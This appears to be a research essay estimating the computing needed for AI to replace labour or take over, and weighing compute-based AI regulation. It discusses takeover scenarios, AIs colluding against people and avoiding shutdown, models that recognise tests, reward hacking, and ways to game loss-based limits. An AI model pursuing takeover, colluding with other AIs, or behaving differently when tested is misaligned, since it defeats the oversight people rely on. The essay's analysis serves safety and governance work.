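Many economists would object that a billion minds could not replace a billion workers, because much of the economy consists of physical work, such as building, farming, nursing and transport, and other work often depends on it. An architect who designs a thousand houses a day adds little if builders can finish only one. William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that as some activities become more productive, those that don't improve take up a growing share of spending. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017 and argued that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

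Whitfill and Wu's formula for research shows how much this matters if we replace labour and research compute with cognitive and physical work. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies cognitive work while physical work stays the same, assuming each initially accounts for half of the economy's output. σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The shares assume competitive markets, in which each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

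| σ | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | Share earned by cognitive work | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Share earned by cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 9% | 2.0 times | 1% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 50% | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 76% | 30 times | 91% |

If σ is 0.5, extra computing can at most double output, and it makes thinking so cheap that the owners of the computers earn almost nothing. The income goes to people who do physical work and to the owners of land and factories, so adding more artificial minds would take an owner further from dominance. If σ is 2, a single owner of all the artificial minds would easily receive more than half of world output.

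Nobody has measured σ for AI. Most economy-wide estimates of how readily machinery replaces labour are below 1, which favours the economists' objection, but they are based on machines that could each do only a few tasks. A monopolist could also keep its income up by running fewer minds and charging more for them, though rivals with their own chips would undercut it.

### Directed workers, then robots

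People who expect an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more factories ever faster, reply that AI would soon loosen the physical bottleneck too, at first without robots. An AI that watched through a camera and spoke through an earpiece could guide an inexperienced worker through a repair or an assembly job. Some estimates suggest that such guidance could roughly double the productivity of manual workers, that better management could triple the output of their firms, and that people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together these gains would raise output about tenfold.

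In Whitfill and Wu's formula with σ at 0.5, 100 times the cognitive work and 10 times the physical work would raise output 18-fold, compared with twofold if physical work did not increase. The tenfold increase in physical work is probably optimistic, since it assumes that nearly all workers and firms could come close to matching the best and would have enough materials and equipment. Even that increase would do little to give the AI's owner economic dominance, because human physical labor would still be the scarce input. Most of the extra income would therefore go to the workers unless the owner had some other power over them.

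Robots would change that, because the owner of the AI could own them as well. Their effect depends on how fast they could multiply. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that value had consisted of new buildings and machines, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management might cut this to one year, while shortages of ore, power or specialised parts would lengthen it. As a rough comparison, builders now take the largest AI data centres from empty land to operation in under two years.

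Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Reaching a billion would take a little over 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year. But production usually gets cheaper with experience. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, reaching a billion would take less than six years. It would take about two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and about eight if it halved after every five. These estimates count from when robots can do every task involved in making more robots, which they can't yet do.

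Each robot or guided worker would also need computing power to direct it. If that takes one brain-equivalent each, a billion robots would need another 10^24 FLOP/s, as much as the billion artificial minds that replace human thought. Chip supply might keep up for a while, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter doubles about every nine months, faster than the number of robots would double at first.

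## How much computing would a takeover or a decisive military lead need?

To seize power, an AI or a group using one would only have to overcome whoever resisted, not do most of the world's work. Estimates of how much thinking that takes range from a few minds to ten billion, partly because they refer to different kinds of defeat.

### A few minds, a population or a civilisation

Yudkowsky thinks the quality of a mind matters far more than the number of minds. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) summarises his classic scenario, in which a system about as able as a person rewrites its own program until it is many orders of magnitude more efficient. It then invents machines, far smaller than a cell, that can build almost anything, and defeats humanity within days or even hours. The early gains come from software, so the system needs only the computers it started on.

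Byrnes assumes less skilled AIs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he writes that one or a few AIs able to do science as well as John von Neumann could probably plan and carry out a global catastrophe. He considers 10^14 FLOP/s more than enough for each, so 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of a single H100, would be enough for ten. This estimate is for causing a catastrophe rather than taking over.

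Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs of roughly human ability could win by outnumbering people, even without superhuman intelligence. Using Cotra's biological anchors report, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

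The calculation depends on training taking an enormous amount of computing. Running 300 million minds for a year at one brain-equivalent (10^15 FLOP/s) each takes about 10^31 FLOP, 100,000 times as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If a 10^26 FLOP run could produce a human-level AI, the same amount of computing would run only about 3,000 such minds for a year.

However, developers own many more chips than one training run needs, and present models use less computing than a brain is thought to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the machines that train a leading model will be able to run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. That number of copies is plausible, since Epoch AI's figures for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 imply that the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could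 run about 3 million copies on long projects. Developers still lack a model that can do everything a capable person can.

Cannell gives the highest figure, in the comments on his own post. He supposes that one human-level mind takes ten graphics chips and 10 kilowatts, and that an AI able to kill everyone would need the mental power of ten billion people, and therefore 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts. He argues that something able to overpower humanity must, almost by definition, be more intelligent than humanity as a whole. He is testing the scenario in which one system suddenly outgrows all of civilisation, and says the minimum intelligence needed for a takeover would probably be lower.

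Another participant thought that ten billion minds was at least five orders of magnitude too high, which would mean 100,000 or fewer, and that even ten million would probably be plenty. They argued that people coordinate very badly, and that most spend their days on things like driving or stacking shelves, which would contribute nothing to such a contest. Cannell thinks economies coordinate people much better than that. Neither side offered a measurement.

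### The estimates on one scale

The table converts these numbers into computing rates. Each mind takes one brain-equivalent, except in the first and last rows. The power figures cover only the chips. Including servers, networking and cooling would at least double them for present hardware. The last column compares each rate with the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents likely to be running at the end of 2026.

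| Minds | FLOP/s | Power, best chips of 2026 | Power at the estimated CMOS limit | Power at Forethought's Landauer bound | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scientists, at Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s each | 10^15 | 100 W | 0.8 W | 0.00003 W | One 40-millionth |
| Ten million | 10^22 | 1 GW | 8 MW | 330 W | A quarter |
| 300 million, for Karnofsky's argument | 3 × 10^23 | 30 GW | 250 MW | 10 kW | 7.5 times |
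| Ten billion | 10^25 | 1 TW | 8 GW | 330 kW | 250 times |
| Ten billion, at Cannell's ten chips each | 10^26 | 10 TW | 83 GW | 3 MW | 2,500 times |

Estimates of the computing needed span eleven orders of magnitude. Chips at the CMOS limit could supply even the largest amount using about a sixth of the electricity the United States generates, if anyone could build enough of them.

Cannell's own figure of 100 terawatts is higher than the table's because he allowed a kilowatt for each chip of 2023. A hundred terawatts is about five times humanity's energy use, but only a 1,700th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels that average 40 watts per square metre could supply it from 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Algeria. So even this machine is physically possible, but money is a much bigger obstacle. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, it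 would cost about $3.8 quadrillion, or some thirty years of world output. With the best chips of 2026 and one brain-equivalent per mind, it would cost about $66 trillion, or roughly half a year's output.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Cannell published the post, objected that an AI wouldn't need to be efficient, because it could make a brain the size of a factory, and one power station would probably supply enough power to disempower humanity. Cannell replied that a gigawatt could power about a million chips, which would cost over $100 billion and be ten times as many as Nvidia then made in a year. He didn't think that 100,000 copies of the resulting model could disempower anyone.

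Less than three years later, OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of equipment, so the shortage of chips was a much weaker barrier than it had seemed in 2023. But Cannell's other judgement has held up so far, because several companies now run models on this scale and none of those models has come close to taking power. In the same exchange he accepted that brain-like chips using 10 watts per mind could eventually support 100 million minds on one gigawatt.

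Both sides of that exchange could agree that efficiency is a poor measure of danger. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that nuclear bombs are dangerous even though they release far less energy per kilogram than an antimatter bomb would.

### Does the threshold rise with the defenders' computing?

Cannell's figure is so high partly because he counts humanity's computers and AI systems among the opposition. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that a sudden takeover gets harder each year it doesn't happen, because people gain better hardware and AI to resist it with. On this view the threshold is relative to the opposition's capabilities, as it is in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

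A simple model shows how much this matters. Let a be the attacker's computing power and d the defenders'. The attacker wins if

a > k × d

where k is the fraction of the defenders' computing that the attacker needs. A skilful attacker who can choose the time and place might need a k far below 1. The table gives the smallest winning share for three invented values of k, counting only AI chips and assuming that the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

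| k | H100-equivalents needed, end of 2026 | H100-equivalents needed, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 135 million |
| 0.1 | 3.6 million | 25 million |
| 0.01 | 400,000 | 2.7 million |

An attacker that kept its share of the world's chips would stay exactly as strong relative to everyone else, but it would fall behind within months if its computing stopped growing. The attacker's task is much harder if human brains are counted too, because eight billion people, at one brain-equivalent each, have 200 times the computing power of all the chips in 2026. But total computing power is a poor predictor of who wins a conflict, as Cortés's victory over the Aztec empire showed.

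The model also assumes that the defenders' AI systems stay on the defenders' side. Karnofsky accepts that if AI were like ordinary military technology, its spread among many companies and governments would keep any one of them from overpowering the rest. But if AIs have different goals from people and work together, he writes, what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

Suppose an attacker controls 4 million of the 40 million chips, so a is a ninth of d. If the AI systems on half of the other chips join the attacker, it has 22 million chips and the defenders have 18 million, even though nobody has bought more. Extra computing therefore raises the threshold only if the defenders can trust the AI that runs on it. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate against people and leaves the reasons to later essays, so he argues for what would follow from such an alliance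 but doesn't establish how likely one is.

Byrnes also objects to relative thresholds because some harms depend mainly on how capable the attacker's AI is in absolute terms. Some people argue that what a careless person's AI can do on one gaming card hardly matters, since large, responsible organisations will always have much more capable AI. Byrnes replies that those organisations may not protect everyone else with it. They might fail to coordinate, they might not try, or attack might be easier than defence. His example is research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments have not banned even though many clever people work for them.

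Cannell disagrees about the danger, although he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. He expects humanity to be very hard to kill by biological means, and harder each year as ordinary AI improves. His main reason, that living things are already extremely efficient, is weak because a cell's energy efficiency has little to do with how well people resist disease. His point about better AI is stronger, since defenders could use it to detect threats earlier and develop treatments faster, but this depends on a willingness to act that Byrnes doubts.

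A commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the first superhuman AI arriving so quickly that no slightly weaker systems exist to help with defence. That has since become less likely, because the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index and open-weight models are only some months behind.

That helps more against an attempt to rule the world, which has to beat every rival that resists, than against a harm that an attacker has to cause only once, where defenders must stop every attempt. For such harms an absolute threshold is the better guide, and it could be as low as a few graphics cards if Byrnes is right about how much computing a mind needs.

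### What computing can't replace

An AI on a server can think and communicate, but it can't move anything by itself. Karnofsky compares it to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks they would still be a serious threat because they could earn money, do research and recruit human allies.

People could try to stop a takeover by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, which would need property and computers that people could not shut down, but he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some. He also expects companies and armies to hand over much of what the AIs need, since it will be profitable to let them run businesses, robots and perhaps weapons. If so, whether AIs gain the physical means for a takeover depends largely on decisions people have yet to make.

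Additional computing is also hard to get. Cannell, who runs a marketplace for graphics chips, estimated in 2023 that only about a tenth of high-end chips were available to rent at any time, and said that owners monitor large systems closely. A tenth of the present stock would be 4 million H100-equivalents, but the shortage of computing in 2026 has probably reduced the share available at short notice.

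An AI operating without people would need power, spare parts and new chips. Byrnes imagines a single server with a solar panel and one remote-controlled robot, which builds a second robot from scrap, and so on. This scenario depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. A gaming PC that draws a kilowatt needs about 25 square metres of solar panels. If each robot instead took 10,000 high-end chips, it would need 7 megawatts and about 17 hectares of panels, and Byrnes agrees that the scenario would then fail. Even if a gaming PC were enough, the scenario doesn't explain how a few robots could make new chips without the industry that makes them now.

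Cannell thinks an AI would have good reason to keep people alive, because human bodies are cheap and versatile robots. He expects a power-seeking AI to work covertly, and thinks that if AI does cause human extinction, it will most likely do so by slowly outcompeting people in the economy. Byrnes doesn't believe that people would stay useful to an AI. As long as they are useful, the AI depends on their cooperation, which they can withhold.

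Some knowledge takes time to get, however fast a mind thinks. Amodei notes that his fast copies might have to wait for the physical world or for other software. If a project needs a year of thinking and a year of experiments, and neither can overlap with the other, the total is

time = (1 year / speed of thought) + 1 year

If a project takes people one year of thinking and one year of experiments, an AI that thinks ten times faster would finish it in 1.1 years instead of two, and one that thinks a hundred times faster would take 1.01 years. More laboratories can shorten the wait if the experiments can run at the same time, and better judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed. But thinking could not have replaced some experiments, such as the tests of reactor-made plutonium at Los Alamos.

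Secret information raises a similar problem. A rival's plans, or the layout of a system that has never been online, may be impossible to deduce from anything an AI has read, so somebody with access would have to reveal them.

A government that wants a military lead already has soldiers, weapons, factories, laboratories and spies, so AI would have to supply only what is missing. The government could therefore need much less computing than an AI acting alone. That is a reason to expect that people using AI to seize power, or one state gaining a decisive advantage, will become possible before AI could take power by itself. People would decide whether to use the lead, but it might be short because other states would also be adding AI to their forces.

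### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Codebreaking depends more on thought than any other kind of military work, and AI has recently produced results in it. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

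The US government had announced the discoveries three days earlier in two notices. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both assessments could be true if an attack is possible in principle but still needs more development, or if it affects only some systems.

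The research reportedly did not break RSA-2048, one of the most important cryptographic systems. RSA-2048 protects online finance and relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) attributes this to the *Financial Times*, which cited two people familiar with the matter.

Computing power alone would not break it either. In September 2026 the engineer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics chips, as Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, describes. Factoring a single 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which means that roughly 1,100 chips were working at once. For the best known general method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows approximately as

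work ∝ exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

By this formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or 10^12 GPU-years. All 40 million H100-equivalents would need about 26,000 years. The formula is only approximate at these sizes, but even a large error would not change the conclusion. An attacker who wants to read such messages needs better mathematics far more than additional computing power, and the December findings were new mathematical ideas.

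They are good evidence that AI can produce strategically relevant results with the computing that companies already own. Neither company has disclosed how much computing it used, but Anthropic's total capacity gives a generous upper bound. All the chips it had at the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Chips at the estimated CMOS limit could do that much with about 9 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which a large power station generates in nine hours. The companies almost certainly used far less, since they also had customers to serve and other models to train.

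The findings are much weaker evidence that AI can deliver a decisive advantage. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't judge how far the weaknesses are from a practical attack. An attacker would also need the encrypted messages, and forces or agents who could act on their contents. Some governments may already have the messages. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to the NSA, US adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

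Two competing companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though it's unclear from their statement whether they found the same ones. They warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A rival that found the same weaknesses could exploit them or help to fix them, as the two companies did.

The companies' response counts against Byrnes's fear that large developers won't use their AI for defence. They told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But defenders have to replace working systems everywhere, which takes much longer than finding a flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities aim to upgrade to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031.

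## What does this mean for rules based on computing power?

Several laws and treaty proposals use training compute to decide which AI models need oversight. Lawmakers care more about what a model can do, but nobody can test that until the model exists. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, and a very large training run needs thousands of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. This method works only if dangerous systems need that much computing. If somebody could train one on a few dozen chips, a law that covered only large runs would not apply to it.

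### Where the laws draw the line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws still allow large models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them, along with a similar law in Illinois, as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

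The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

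California is less flexible, because moving its 10^26 compute line now takes a new law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators changed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They excluded models below the compute line, raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation.

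As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models that matter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) pointed out this weakness before any of the American laws passed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 would have needed only 1.2 to 2.7 × 10^25 by December 2026. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

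In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) advised governments to set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, based on its current understanding of how much computation it takes to train potentially dangerous models. Its proposed rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

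Anthropic's line would bring more of the company's own models under regulation, so the advice isn't obviously self-serving. However, the size test would exempt small firms whatever they built. The line would also still miss Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5, which each took less than 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. And if algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a line at 10^25 FLOP today will be as out of date by early 2028 as California's is now.

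### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a much lower threshold and a much stricter rule. In November 2025 its governance team proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can do it safely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the proposed thresholds.

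The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and let inspectors monitor or pause it. People could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Clusters of more than 16 H100s would come under supervision.

The table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach each threshold, assuming H100s run at full speed, which they rarely do in training.

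| Training compute | Where it is the line | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York | 11,600 | 200 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, Anthropic's advice | 1,160 | 20 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ban | 116 | 2 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's monitoring | About 1 | 7 days |
| 10^20 FLOP | Nowhere | 1, in 28 hours | 1.7 hours |

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach the ban threshold. It thinks inspectors might notice such a long run, but concedes that they probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters this small. Ten such clusters, hidden and sharing the work, could finish in 73 days if the connections between them didn't slow them down.

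MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP as a precaution, not as an estimate of where danger begins. It writes that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. If algorithms and data stay the same, developers can predict how a model's loss will fall as training compute grows, but not which abilities will come with a given loss. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the threshold below the leading models of 2025, even though it did not consider those models dangerous enough to ban.

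The paper openly calls this choice a gamble. The agreement would fail if 10^24 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms that existed when the agreement began, or if 10^22 FLOP were enough with algorithms that people developed in secret afterwards. MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect after one or two years, and that delay increases the risk because algorithms would keep improving. If they improved threefold each year, 10^24 FLOP would become 3 to 9 times as effective before the agreement began. If they improved sixfold, it would become 6 to 36 times as effective.

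backslashN called the low compute figures for Claude "really bad news" for treaties that depend on verifying computing power. In reply, Vladimir Nesov said that it depends on how much computing dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that algorithms found in 2026 multiply effective compute by about three, so that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still take around 10^26 FLOP to train. That is a hundred times MIRI's ban line. If danger begins with models like Fable, the ban has a comfortable margin for now. But it has none if Byrnes is right that a new kind of algorithm could reach human level with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is only a quarter of the amount that would trigger monitoring.

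### Could the line be lower still?

Byrnes's most optimistic guess is that a gaming card could train such a system in about two weeks, which would take 10^20 FLOP. Governments could not enforce a ban at that level, since they would have to watch every gaming PC as well as every data centre. Many people would also break it by accident. MIRI set its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly to keep hobbyists and ordinary users from accidentally breaking the rules.

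Better chips would make small training runs even harder to find. With H100s, a run that reaches 10^24 FLOP in 100 days draws about 80 kilowatts, not counting cooling. With chips at the estimated CMOS limit, it would draw about 400 watts, roughly as much as a gaming PC.

MIRI's proposed agreement would restrict research on algorithms to keep the computing requirement from falling. Inspectors would probably check monitored runs against a list of methods that existed before the agreement took effect. If nobody found better methods or better data, 10^24 FLOP would yield no more capability after ten years than on the first day.

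Enforcing this would be difficult, because research is much easier to hide than a data centre. An experiment of the size used in *TasteVal* takes about a seventieth of the computing that would trigger monitoring, and a secret team could run as many of them as it liked. These experiments would miss some of the most valuable improvements, which show up only in large runs. But the algorithm Byrnes expects might come from a theory of the brain and need no large run.

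MIRI adds that research limits would be harder to verify if many people had AI that could do AI research. The agreement would let people keep existing models, and those of late 2026 are much closer to being able to do AI research than the ones MIRI had in mind. Research limits would therefore delay AI progress for longer if they began soon, but it is doubtful that they could remain effective for decades.

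Plan A, an international proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes the opposite approach to research and would make developers publish their algorithms, on the theory that only monitored clusters would be large enough to exploit them. A commenter on backslashN's post thought Anthropic's figures implied that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. This seems right, and it is a bigger problem for a treaty that spreads new algorithms than for one that suppresses them.

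### Rules based on tested capability

A rule based on what models can do would cover a dangerous model however little computing power went into it. Anthropic's framework says governments may eventually need such a rule because the computing power required to train dangerous models may fall.

MIRI objects that tests come too late, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. Testing models repeatedly during training would help. In November 2026 California's government recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

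Tests can also give wrong results. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and a good score may not mean good performance in real work, as Epoch AI found with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic compared four recent Claude models and found the most test awareness in Fable 5.2.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule that needs less measurement. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next, and inspectors would mostly need to check dates and how companies used their models.

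Lifland and colleagues think the best rule in principle would limit risk itself, for example to a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and a company could advance quickly if it showed that its methods were safe. But no one can measure such a risk objectively, and Lifland and colleagues accept that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse the rule.

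### Rules based on a company's computing

If developers can stay at the frontier with modest training runs, the total computing they use for research may be a better guide to how fast they will progress than the size of any one run. Lifland and colleagues suggest that regulators could make companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

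In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing on capabilities research. Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting this to 15 per cent would roughly halve the pace of software progress if research labour stayed the same, or reduce it to about a quarter if AI did all that labour on the same chips. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover unless a more durable policy follows.

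Such a cap needs a definition of capabilities research that companies can't easily evade. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to work on safety and serve customers. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than letting companies pass off capabilities research as something else.

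A cap is also easy to reverse, because a company can move its chips back to capabilities research at once if it breaks the cap or the cap ends. Like Anthropic's size test, a cap applies only to companies that regulators know about. That is sensible if AI research needs many large experiments, but it would not restrain a small group that had found a much more efficient algorithm.

### Limits on pretraining loss

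In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is e^loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so it falls as loss falls. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computing, which makes it a better guide to a model's ability than FLOP. It is a single number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. But choosing a loss limit would be as hard as choosing a FLOP limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

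A limit on pretraining loss would also ignore what models learn afterwards, so it could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit just below that level would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in those years.

Developers could manipulate the measure too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Less obvious tricks could work as well. Suppose that one time in a thousand a model gave the correct token a probability of 10^-10 instead of one half. Its loss would rise by

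0.001 × ln(0.5 / 10^-10) ≈ 0.022

which is as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a whole year before February 2026. Auditors could catch this by inspecting the training data and code, or by briefly retraining the model to see whether its loss dropped. But some changes are hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which a company might have good reasons to do.

Kaplan also worries that companies could manipulate their results. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Making a model look worse on a broad index of capabilities is riskier, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

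He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In an automated audit of the four recent Claude models, the misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, since Fable 5.2 may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning.

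Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using. Capabilities could jump if a company later broke the limit or somebody stole the methods. They also suspect that existing base models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. They still support the proposal because it would slow progress for a while and give companies a standard to improve, but they would like it to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too.

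Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, such as capability scores taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would test models before release. Amodei has suggested that companies also wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for capabilities research, so that evaluators have time to examine it.
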